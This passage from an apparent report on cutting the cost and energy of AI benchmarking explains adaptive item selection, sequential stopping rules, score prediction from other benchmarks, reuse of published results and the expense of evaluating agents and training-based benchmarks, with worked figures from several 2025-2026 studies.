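Adaptive item choice makes models harder to compare because they answer different items. That rules out a paired comparison, and two models' ability estimates are comparable only if the estimated item difficulties are right. To repeat the test, another team also needs to know which items the model saw and in what order, so Ling and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs.

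The difficulty estimates also go out of date. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so when a stronger model quickly reaches them, the test can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly re-estimating the difficulties with results from new models.

A single ability scale can also be misleading. When they fitted one scale across all six benchmarks, a model called Amber appeared to improve on TruthfulQA during training, although it was becoming less truthful. They therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

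### Ranking models with about 2% of the items

Fluid Benchmarking needs answers that are right or wrong, but evaluators usually grade summaries and translations on a continuous scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such scores and added a procedure for ranking several models at once:

1. Give each model at least ten items.
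2. Rank the models by estimated ability, and calculate how likely each neighbouring pair is to be in the right order.
3. Stop if every pair reaches 95% confidence.
4. Otherwise, pick a model from an unresolved pair, favouring one that is cheap to run and has an uncertain estimate. Give it the most informative item and return to step 2.
5. If the budget runs out, report the unresolved pairs as ties.

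The confidence in step 2 depends on the gap between the two abilities divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the abilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and both standard errors are 0.2, the confidence is 92% and the ranker keeps testing. Roughly doubling the number of items would raise the confidence to about 98%.

Balkır and colleagues had full results for 21 models on five tasks, including translation and summarising government reports. They repeatedly held out four of the models and ranked them with a budget equal to 20 items each. The ranker used an average of 87 items in total for the four models, or 2% of a full evaluation.

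Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Average agreement with the full ranking was 0.75 for the adaptive ranker, 0.71 for a fixed subset of informative items and 0.62 for random items. Four models make six pairs, and the adaptive ranker put about 0.8 of them in the wrong order on average, compared with 1.1 for random items.

The ranker's confident orderings were correct 99% of the time. But with a budget of 2%, it reported 51% of pairs as ties, whereas the full evaluation left only 26% unresolved. Balkır and colleagues found that without the budget limit, the ranker would have stopped at 30 to 100 items per model, depending on the task. The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so with five models, they put the chance of at least one false ordering at up to 18%.

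Adaptive choice helped most when the new models came from unfamiliar families. On TruthfulQA, the fixed subset ranked three such models in roughly reverse order, while the adaptive ranker's τ was 0.57 with one scoring method and 0.87 with the other. Three models is a very small sample, but the failure is serious because the results from a fixed subset don't show when it has happened.

These figures exclude calibration, which took the equivalent of 68 full runs, so the method breaks even after about 70 evaluations. Step 4 also favours models with low API prices, so an evaluator who wants to save electricity should use estimated energy per item instead of price.

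### Flash-HELM: a rough ranking first

A simpler kind of adaptive test draws its items at random and adapts only how many it uses. Perlitz and colleagues designed Flash-HELM on the principle that a leaderboard should rank its best models more precisely than its weak ones. They accept an error of four places for models ranked 20th or lower, three for 10th to 19th, two for 5th to 9th and one for the top four. Flash-HELM runs the full benchmark on any model that may be the best, though even the full benchmark can't reliably determine which model ranks first.

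A new model starts with a sample of 20 items and can move up to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them. After each sample, the algorithm works out the best rank the model could plausibly have. If the ranking from 20 items could be off by six places, testing stops for a model in 30th place, which is 24th at best, but continues with a larger sample for a model in 12th place, which could be 6th.

Perlitz and colleagues tried this in a small test on seven models added to HELM after their main analysis. The ranks were all within the accepted errors, and the computation fell by a factor of up to 200. If the sample sizes are per scenario, that maximum would be consistent with a model that stops after the first sample, because 20 items in each of HELM's 16 scenarios is 320 items instead of 65,000.

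Early stopping can reduce a leaderboard's energy use by a much smaller percentage than it reduces the number of items, because the models that need the most items may also use the most energy per item. Each open model in HELM took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours to evaluate. Suppose nine weak models would each take 540 GPU-hours for a full run but stop after the first sample, while one strong model runs in full and takes 4,200. The number of items falls by 90%, but GPU-hours fall by only 53%.

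### Why stopping at the first significant gap misleads

An evaluator comparing two models might check the results after every batch and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant. This practice, known as peeking, produces too many false positives.

Even if the models are equally good, the measured gap between them drifts by chance as results come in. A single check at the end has a 5% chance of finding a gap large enough to look significant. Each extra check adds another chance, and stopping at the first such gap means that later results can't correct the mistake. The table gives standard figures for evenly spaced checks.

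| Number of checks | False findings with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors | Threshold that keeps false findings at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

The last column is the Pocock rule, which comes from clinical trials. The evaluator decides on the number of checks in advance and uses the same stricter threshold at each one. Because of the stricter threshold, a test with five checks needs up to about 23% more items than a single fixed test to have the same 80% chance of detecting a true difference. The rule saves items when the gap between the models is large enough to stop early, but it can use more than a fixed test when they are nearly equal.

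Other rules let the evaluator check after every answer without planning the number of checks. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that, when there is no real effect, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An evaluator who reports an effect only when the measure reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false finding, no matter how often they check.

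### What sequential testing saves

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied the Pocock rule to 206 models' recorded answers to questions about images. The full benchmark had about 14,400 items from six datasets. The study began with 600 items, added 100 at a time, and tried different stopping rules for different purposes.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Share of the items used |
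|---|---|
| A model's score to within 3 points | 15% |
| A model's score to within 2.5 points | 20% |
| A model's score to within 2 points | 30% |
| A model's score to within 1.5 points | About 50% |
| Which models score at least 60, and their scores to within 2 points | 30% |
| The order of five strong models, ignoring gaps under 2 points | 60% |
| Whether a new model beats the current one by at least 2 points | 63% |

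The savings are largest when a rough score is enough and smallest when choosing between good models. They also vary with the set-up. In the experiment with the 60-point cut-off, scoring every model to within 2 points took 50% of the items rather than 30%.

Models with similar scores need the most testing to tell apart. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed no more than 40% of the items. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs remained unresolved even then. An evaluator can avoid much of this testing by deciding beforehand that gaps under, say, 2 points don't matter, and stopping once the results show that the models are that close.

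Arviv and colleagues also tested a fixed sample of 1,200 items, which separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for sequential testing. The two methods weren't limited to the same number of items, because the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many on a difficult pair. The result still shows that a small fixed sample leaves many real differences undetected. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so a ranking built from these pairs would contain more false findings than the 5% limit suggests.

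Another team that repeats the test with the items in a different order may stop at a different point and report a slightly different score. Publishing the random seed and the stopping rule makes the result easier to reproduce.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Peeking at interim results does less harm when the stopping rule depends on precision, because the test stops once the range of uncertainty is narrow, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses such a rule. It needs no calibrated items, and it can stop repeating a single item or end the whole test.

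Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. In each setting, he collected all of the roughly 2,000 answers and then checked where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers and changed scores by 0.6 points on average.

Ten runs per item is a generous baseline, since repeat runs usually add much less information than new items do. When answers were marked right or wrong, optstop kept about 320 to 820 of them, more than the 200 needed to run every item once. An evaluator who had planned a single run per item would have saved nothing. The largest savings came with continuous scores, where optstop stopped after 54 to 142 answers, before running every item.

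Early stopping is riskier when success is rare. A model that completes a dangerous task once in 200 tries will often fail the first 50, and its score will then appear to be zero with little uncertainty. optstop therefore multiplies the width of the uncertainty range by five when the success rate is below 1%, which delays stopping.

The tool's ranges can also be too narrow. In a simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that choosing items adaptively can violate the tool's assumptions, so an evaluator can't assume that combining it with Fluid Benchmarking will give both savings.

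### From fewer items to less energy

None of these studies measured energy. Hofmann et al., Perlitz et al. and Arviv et al. counted items or model calls, Pilditch counted answers, and Balkır et al. counted items and API spending. Balkır et al. say that their method reduces the environmental footprint of comparing models. That is very likely true once the method has saved more computation than its calibration used, but they give no figure in kilowatt-hours.

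Adaptive testing may reduce energy use by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of items, because a test that waits for each answer before choosing the next item can't process many items together. The 2025 OLMo study implies that sending prompts once a second instead of all at once takes roughly 20 times as much energy per prompt. If the same were true of an adaptive test, using 50 times fewer items would cut energy by a factor of only 2.5. Adaptive tests also give strong models harder items, which may lead to longer answers.

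Evaluators can mostly avoid this penalty. Flash-HELM has at most five rounds, and Arviv and colleagues add 100 items at a time, so both give the GPU many items to process at once. An evaluator using Fluid Benchmarking could choose ten items per round instead of one, or run several benchmarks on the same model at the same time. If the model is behind an API, the provider can combine the evaluator's requests with those of other customers, so serial rounds mainly make the evaluation slower.

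## Reusing earlier results instead of running tests again

Smaller and adaptive tests still require running the new model on part of the benchmark. Sometimes an evaluator can skip a benchmark entirely by predicting the score from other results or using a result someone else has published.

### Predicting a score from other benchmarks

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells.

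A model that does well in one mathematics competition usually does well in the next, and strong models beat weak ones on nearly everything, so a few numbers per model can summarise most of its scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores and tried to predict them, two numbers per model gave the smallest error. The first roughly measures general ability, and the second separates models by field, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

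Their method, BenchPress, fills an empty cell with this formula:

**Predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂**

The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. BenchPress starts from random values and adjusts the u's and v's in turn until they fit the known scores, with a penalty on large values.

Suppose the overall average is 60, the model usually scores 10 points above average, and scores on the benchmark are usually 20 points below average. Adding these offsets to the average gives a prediction of 50. If the benchmark tests coding and the model is unusually good at it, u₂v₂ might add 6 points and raise the prediction to 56. BenchPress does this arithmetic on a stretched scale, where going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51% because it halves the number of mistakes.

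With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. For a model that scores 50%, a random sample of about 54 items has the same median error. In that sense, a prediction replaces about 54 answers rather than the thousands in a full benchmark. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 54 answers take about 0.36 kilowatt-hours in the hypothetical set-up used for the cost identity, so for exam-style questions, running the sample is probably better than predicting the score. Prediction saves much more when a single item takes a lot of energy, as in tests of agents.

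Some of the error comes from the public scores, which were produced with different prompts, reasoning settings and evaluation software. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, changing the software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress predicts the score that would probably be reported publicly, which may differ from the score in a controlled test.

With scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, the study's median error fell to 3.93 points. This result looks better than it is because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table and counted the known scores as predictions with zero error.

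They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Each known score again counted as an error of zero. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so with ten known, about a third of the errors are automatically zero. The reported median is then close to the lower quartile of the errors on the scores that were actually predicted.

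Predictions were better at ordering models. They put 84% of all pairs in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart.

Several signs suggest that a prediction is unreliable:

- Few other models have scores on the benchmark, or their scores are widely spread.
- No other benchmark in the table tracks it closely.
- The new model has few known scores, or no similar model is in the table.
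- The table contains only much older models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined signs like these with the disagreement between several prediction methods to estimate the risk of each prediction. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.8 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and run only the remaining benchmarks.

But a predicted score can be wrong even when the estimated risk of error is low. If a developer has found a better way to teach coding, or a model has memorised one benchmark's answers, the real score will depart from the pattern on which the prediction is based. Scores are also hard to predict for models stronger than any in the table, and subsets chosen from older models' results have the same problem. Predicted scores are useful for deciding what to test next, but they are not evidence of what a new model can do, and a results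 table should never present them as measurements.

### Choosing which benchmarks to run

An evaluator who plans to run a few benchmarks and predict scores on the rest has to choose which ones to run. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* compares selection rules on 11 tables of public scores. Two dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation in a table of 5,452 models and 57 MMLU subjects, but it took eight in a table that merged nine leaderboards and covered 114 benchmarks. An evaluator may therefore be able to estimate only two numbers per model from a sparse table, even if models differ in more ways.

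The paper recommends a rule called facility location. The rule scores a set of selected benchmarks by taking every benchmark's correlation with the most similar one in the set, counting negative correlations as zero, and adding up the results. At each step, it adds the benchmark that raises this score most.

Suppose there are five tests. Two chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and a law test and a history test have a correlation of 0.8. Each chemistry test has a correlation of 0.3 with law and with history. A puzzle test is unrelated to the rest. The rule first selects a chemistry test, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.5. The options for the next step are:

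| Test to add | Increase in the total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other chemistry test | 0.1 | The first one already predicts it well |
| Puzzle test | 1.0 | It covers only itself |
| Law test | 1.2 | It covers itself and most of history |

The rule selects the law test. Rules from information theory can select the puzzle test because it is the hardest to predict, even though it doesn't help predict the other tests. In the paper's experiments, facility location was never significantly worse than two such rules and three simple baselines, and was significantly better in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons.

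When benchmarks require different amounts of resources, the rule divides each gain by the resources used, which could be measured in kilowatt-hours. The rule depends on reliable correlations, though, and an earlier version of the BenchPress table had too few shared scores to provide them.

### Estimating a score from stored answers

A score leaves out most of the information that a run produces. Two models can both score 60% while writing very different answers, and those answers may show which earlier models a new one resembles. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use them in four steps:

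1. Ask the new model a few questions that earlier models have already answered.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
3. Place all the models on a map with eight dimensions, where models that answer alike are close together.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the earlier models' full scores from their positions, and apply it to the new model.

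None of these steps requires marking the new answers, so the method can also save the energy a judge model would use. Computing the embeddings uses some energy, but this step is unnecessary for multiple-choice answers.

Helm and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of HELM, with up to 95 models. They excluded every model from the new model's own family. The table gives the average error in percentage points. "Direct" is the plain score on the questions asked, and "stored" is the estimate from stored answers.

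| Task | Average of earlier models, no questions | Direct, 1 question | Stored, 1 question | Direct, 64 questions | Stored, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9.3 | 46.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 13.1 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 35.3 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The gains with one question look large mainly because a direct score from a single right-or-wrong question is always 0% or 100%. A fairer baseline is to guess the average score of the earlier models, which takes no questions. Compared with that guess, one question barely helped in law but helped a lot in mathematics. With 64 mathematics questions, the direct score was more accurate than the stored-answer estimate.

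Helm and colleagues recommend a weighted average of the two estimates that gives the direct score more weight as the number of questions grows. They suggest running about 10% of the benchmark, which is 44 questions for the mathematics task.

The method requires all models to have answered the same questions, and shared collections rarely meet that condition. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removed it in November by also comparing answers to similar questions:

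**Similarity of two models = sum of (question similarity × answer similarity) ÷ sum of question similarity**

The sums include every pairing of a question one model answered with a question the other answered. A pair of answers about contract law counts for more than a pair with one answer about contract law and one about algebra.

The new model answered one question on each of 18 HELM tasks, and each estimate drew on all 18 answers. The average error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the direct score. On 16 tasks from another collection, where each estimate drew on 16 answers, the average error was 7.0 points, compared with 22.4 for the direct score.

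On HELM, the method was about as accurate with one question per task as direct scoring was with four, but with eight questions direct scoring was better. The method therefore saved about three answers per task, which saves very little energy on multiple-choice questions but could save a lot if each answer takes an agent an hour.

The extended method can also estimate a score on a task the new model hasn't attempted. Combined with a method like BenchPress, it reduced the average error from 9.6 points to 6.9 on the second collection, but only from 10.5 to 10.0 on HELM. Helm and colleagues removed scores at random for these tests. In practice, which scores are missing depends partly on which benchmarks developers choose to run, so the errors may be larger.

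### Publishing results item by item

Stored-answer methods depend on someone keeping and sharing the answers. The second collection in the November study came from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026.

As Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, explain, each record describes one run:

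- who ran the evaluation and where the result comes from;
- which model they tested, and through which provider or software;
- settings such as temperature and the limit on output;
- the scores, how to interpret them, and any estimate of uncertainty.

An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for each item, along with any use of tools by an agent. Evaluators can generate these files by running converters on the logs of HELM and two other common evaluation programs. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a similar converter for leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and SWE-bench.

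By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. In November, Helm and colleagues counted only 165 models and 36 benchmarks with item-level results, and just 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had any.

Use of the format is also spreading. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can post their scores to a model's page. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards* site, which draws on the database, covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric in its June paper, and the coalition now lists 134,652. OpenEval, a separate project, also collects results item by item. Every Eval Ever is already a large catalogue of scores, but most of its entries don't include answers that others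 could reuse.

Many records also lack the settings needed to compare their scores. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results didn't identify the service that ran the model. Such details can change a score substantially. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the evaluation software. The database keeps conflicting results as separate records, so an evaluator has to check which one matches the intended set-up.

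### What reuse would save

If each full run serves r groups instead of one, the energy falls by a fraction of 1 − 1/r. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who all pay for overlapping tests. Suppose all four want Kimi K3's results on the Vals Index, at the lower estimate of 636 kilowatt-hours per run:

| What the four groups do | Energy | Saving |
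|---|---|---|
| All four run the full index | 2,544 kWh | None |
| Two run it and two reuse the results | 1,272 kWh | 50% |
| One runs it and three each repeat 10% as a check | 827 kWh | 67% |
| One runs it and three reuse the results | 636 kWh | 75% |

The article argues that using each expensive run twice would save more money than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. Its figures don't support this for agent benchmarks, where using each run twice halves the cost and shortening the benchmark cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more plausible for tests that nobody has found a way to shorten.

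The total saving depends on how many runs are duplicates, which nobody has measured. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in its collection. Companies and researchers may repeat many tests without publishing the results, which this figure would miss. If 10% of planned runs would duplicate a usable result, reuse could cut the number of runs by at most 10%, and by less if groups ran other tests instead.

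Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This shows how much the collection is worth, but it isn't money saved, because nobody was planning to repeat all the runs.

### Telling useful replication from redundant runs

Some repeated runs reveal mistakes. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

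Batzner and colleagues also repeated 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the official run and the repeat used different items because the data-processing software had ordered the rows differently. On another, anyone reusing the official records would have got blank answers and a score of zero for a Pythia model, while the repeat produced text and a low score above zero.

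A repeat is redundant if its outcome couldn't change anyone's conclusion. The table applies that test to some common situations.

| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| The settings match, the answers are public, and someone independent has checked them | Reuse the result |
| Important settings or the item-level answers are missing | Ask for them, and run the test if nobody can supply them |
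| Only the developer has reported the score, and a decision depends on it | Repeat a random sample independently |
| A different prompt, program or provider might change the score | Repeat a sample and change only that factor |
| The provider has updated the model under the same name | Test the new version |

*Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat them. When developers and outside testers reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside testers gave 17% of them on average. When these details are missing, running the test again may be the only way to get an interpretable result. Whoever reruns it should publish the settings and answers so that a third group doesn't have to repeat the work.

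A sample has to be large enough to detect the discrepancy that matters. When the model and items are the same, only variation between repeat answers adds noise. If that variation is 0.10, as in the earlier worked examples, repeating 10% of the Vals Index, or 216 tasks, gives an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy of about 8.5 points. That sample would almost certainly reveal a gap as large as the one between LLaMA 65B's two scores. Detecting a 3-point discrepancy equally reliably would take about 1,740 of the 2,157 tasks, or 81%.

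## Evaluating agents and models that must be trained

Most methods for shrinking benchmarks were developed for question sets, where each item takes one prompt and one answer. When testing an agent, each item is a rollout, meaning one attempt at a task. A rollout usually takes many model calls, and the agent may run commands or open web pages between them. Some benchmarks also require training new models as part of the test.

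### Why one agent task uses so much energy

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by a whole server while a 27-billion-parameter model worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs. They also tested the model on mathematics problems.

| Item, with reasoning on | Output tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|
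| MATH-500 problem | 1,800 | 0.015 kWh |
| AIME problem | 10,500 | 0.087 kWh |
| SWE-bench Verified task | About 51,000 | 0.83 kWh |

When the same server handled many chat requests at once, it used 0.92 joules per output token. At that rate, one agent task uses as much energy as 6,500 answers of 500 tokens each.

This is partly because an agent rereads its history with each model call. Suppose it makes 40 calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens of commands, file contents and error messages. The history ends up 80,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1.64 million tokens in total. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, but Luo and colleagues still found that later steps took longer and therefore used more energy.

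Agents use energy even while waiting for their tools to finish. While the agent ran commands or tests, the two GPUs still drew about 150 watts, compared with 800 when the model was generating text, and the CPUs stayed busy. Measuring only the GPUs missed about 44% of the energy.

But the largest factor was probably that the server worked on one task at a time. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the busy chat server. The mathematics problems, which also ran one at a time but without tools, used 32 times as much as the chat server. Growing histories and tools therefore seem to have only about doubled the energy per token. An evaluator could probably avoid much of the remaining increase by running many rollouts at once on the same GPUs.

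These results come from one server and one model, and measurements of this kind are rare. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) measured three web agents and showed that energy per token is a poor guide to total energy use. On one part of a benchmark, run on A100 GPUs, MindAct used less than a hundredth as much energy per token as AutoWebGLM, but it processed so many more tokens that it used 0.42 kilowatt-hours in total, compared with AutoWebGLM's 0.09. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* found that measured energy generally rises as agent set-ups become more complex. Most other published figures for agents are in dollars or GPU-hours, apart from estimates such as those from Vals AI.

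### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what it costs to test agents. The researchers ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total. On average, each cost $1.84 and used 115,000 tokens. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, because they expected that test to cost about $20,000.

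The bill depends heavily on the scaffold, which is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its steps. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. That comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, but the same leaderboard has results for each model with both scaffolds:

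| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | $171, 42.3% | $736, 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $246, 36.7% | $1,577, 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | $271, 30.3% | $237, 36.3% |

Within a row, the price per token is fixed, so a larger bill mostly reflects more tokens and probably more energy. Switching GPT-5 to Browser-Use made the test four times as expensive and lowered the score by 10 points. For GPT-4.1, the same switch saved money and raised the score. An evaluator therefore can't pick one economical scaffold for every model, but a trial on a few tasks before the full run would reveal a cost gap as large as GPT-5's.

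Reducing the model's reasoning doesn't reliably save energy either. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning brought no gain in accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that evaluators could often use less. But *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) reports a case where less reasoning slowed down a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,600 tokens per task, compared with 4,100 at medium effort, but it kept repeating actions that didn't work. It took 56 steps instead of 33, needed almost twice as long, and scored 34% instead of 58%. An energy estimate based on output tokens would wrongly favour the low setting.

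Failed runs add to the cost of evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on customer-service tests, but had to discard the results after discovering that the scaffold's worked examples included items from the test.

Most of the leaderboard's results come from a single run because repeat runs were too expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running everything eight times, enough to check whether agents succeed on every try, would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

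### Benchmarks that train models

Some benchmarks test a design for a neural network instead of a finished model, so the evaluator has to train the design before scoring it. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of physical simulations, such as fluid flows and supernova explosions. For each dataset, the evaluator trains the new design at five learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the weights. Each training run takes 12 hours on one H100 GPU:

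**16 datasets × 5 learning rates × 12 hours = 960 H100-hours**

If an H100 draws 600 watts, the GPUs alone use 576 kilowatt-hours. With server and building overhead, using Morrison and colleagues' factors, the total is about 1,200 kilowatt-hours, more than a US home uses in a month. Comparing four designs takes 3,840 H100-hours and about 4,800 kilowatt-hours.

In other benchmarks, the agent does the training. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours and one A10 GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks, each with up to eight hours on one to six H100s. The table uses the same overhead factors and assumes an A10 draws its maximum of 150 watts.

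| One pass through | GPU-hours | Estimated electricity |
|---|---|---|
| The Well, one design | 960 (H100) | 1,200 kWh |
| MLE-bench | 1,800 (A10) | 560 kWh |
| RE-Bench | 56–336 (H100) | 70–420 kWh |

MLE-bench takes almost twice as many GPU-hours as The Well but probably uses less than half the electricity. It could use even less, because the GPU may be idle while the agent writes code. But the estimate leaves out the electricity used by the agent's own model. In one pass, OpenAI's o1-preview processed 127.5 million input tokens and generated 15 million output tokens. Generating the output would take about 10 kilowatt-hours at the rate Thomas and colleagues assumed for ProMoral-Bench, or about 400 at the rate the Vals estimate implies for Kimi K3.

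Item selection doesn't help much here, because training uses most of the energy and must finish before the evaluator can score anything. An evaluator could instead stop unpromising training runs early. If The Well's five learning rates each ran for two hours and only the best one continued to twelve, the total would fall from 960 hours to 320. However, this could eliminate a learning rate that looks poor after two hours but would have been the best after twelve.

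Another option is to do all the training once and publish the results. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips to train a large set of network designs. Researchers who compare methods for searching among those designs can now look up each result in a table instead of using between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours on a comparison. If a TPU-hour counts the same as a GPU-hour, the table saves as much computing time as it took to build after about 8,800 comparisons of 100 hours each. Researchers still have to train any design that isn't in the table.

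### Running fewer agent tasks

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since these reveal the most about an agent's ability. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports the reduction as 2- to 3.5-fold.

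Rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmark. The rank correlation averaged 0.95 for unseen agents and 0.93 for agents with an unseen scaffold. Predicted scores were much less dependable. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, subsets explained 90% of the variation in full scores for unseen agents but only 65% for unseen scaffolds. Ndzomga therefore recommends that leaderboards using the filter publish rankings instead of raw scores.

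The filter's advantage over random selection varied by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both methods had a correlation of 0.98. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the filter kept about 15 of 45 tasks and had a correlation of 0.90. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.78, and the worst had 0.59. The filter failed on SciCode, whose scientific programming problems are so hard that only 4 of 65 fell within the range.

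Building the filter also requires running the first five to ten agents on every task. Suppose an operator runs ten agents only to build a filter that keeps 21 of 50 tasks. By Bean and colleagues' formula, the filter starts to save rollouts overall with the 18th new agent. If a question set were cut a hundredfold, the savings would start with the 11th.

Aggarwal and colleagues made a larger cut. They describe each task by how well every earlier agent did on it, then look for a small set of tasks with the same mix of patterns as the full benchmark. They do this by minimising energy distance, a statistical measure unrelated to electricity. They accept a subset only if, for agents left out of the selection, its rank correlation with the full results is at least 0.95.

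For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, and evaluation time fell by 84.9%. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, an agent's energy use closely followed its running time, so the energy saving is probably similar. But OSWorld 2.0, which has longer and harder tasks, needed 52 of 63. GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes per task there, compared with about two on OSWorld, so the method saved the least on the benchmark with the slowest tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues also warn that the subsets may need checking again as agents improve.

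Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, set a stricter test. He replayed published results to find how many tasks an evaluator needs before a partial run gives the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark. A partial run had to meet three conditions:

- It gave the wrong verdict in no more than 5% of cases, in either direction.
- It covered every group of tasks, such as every software project, roughly in proportion.
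- It left no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% |

Small subsets of SWE-bench Lite seldom ranked two agents in the wrong order, but they left too many comparisons undecided. These figures use a strict standard that counts any difference in the full scores, even a single task. Even the full benchmark can't reliably separate agents that close. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when only leads of more than 5 or 10 percentage points counted.

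Huang's figures are compatible with Ndzomga's. Ndzomga's 21 tasks from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the original, but many neighbouring agents can swap places even when the correlation is that high. A developer who wants to know roughly where an agent stands can use the small subset, while a company choosing between two similar agents may need nearly the whole benchmark.

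### Why question sets shrink much further

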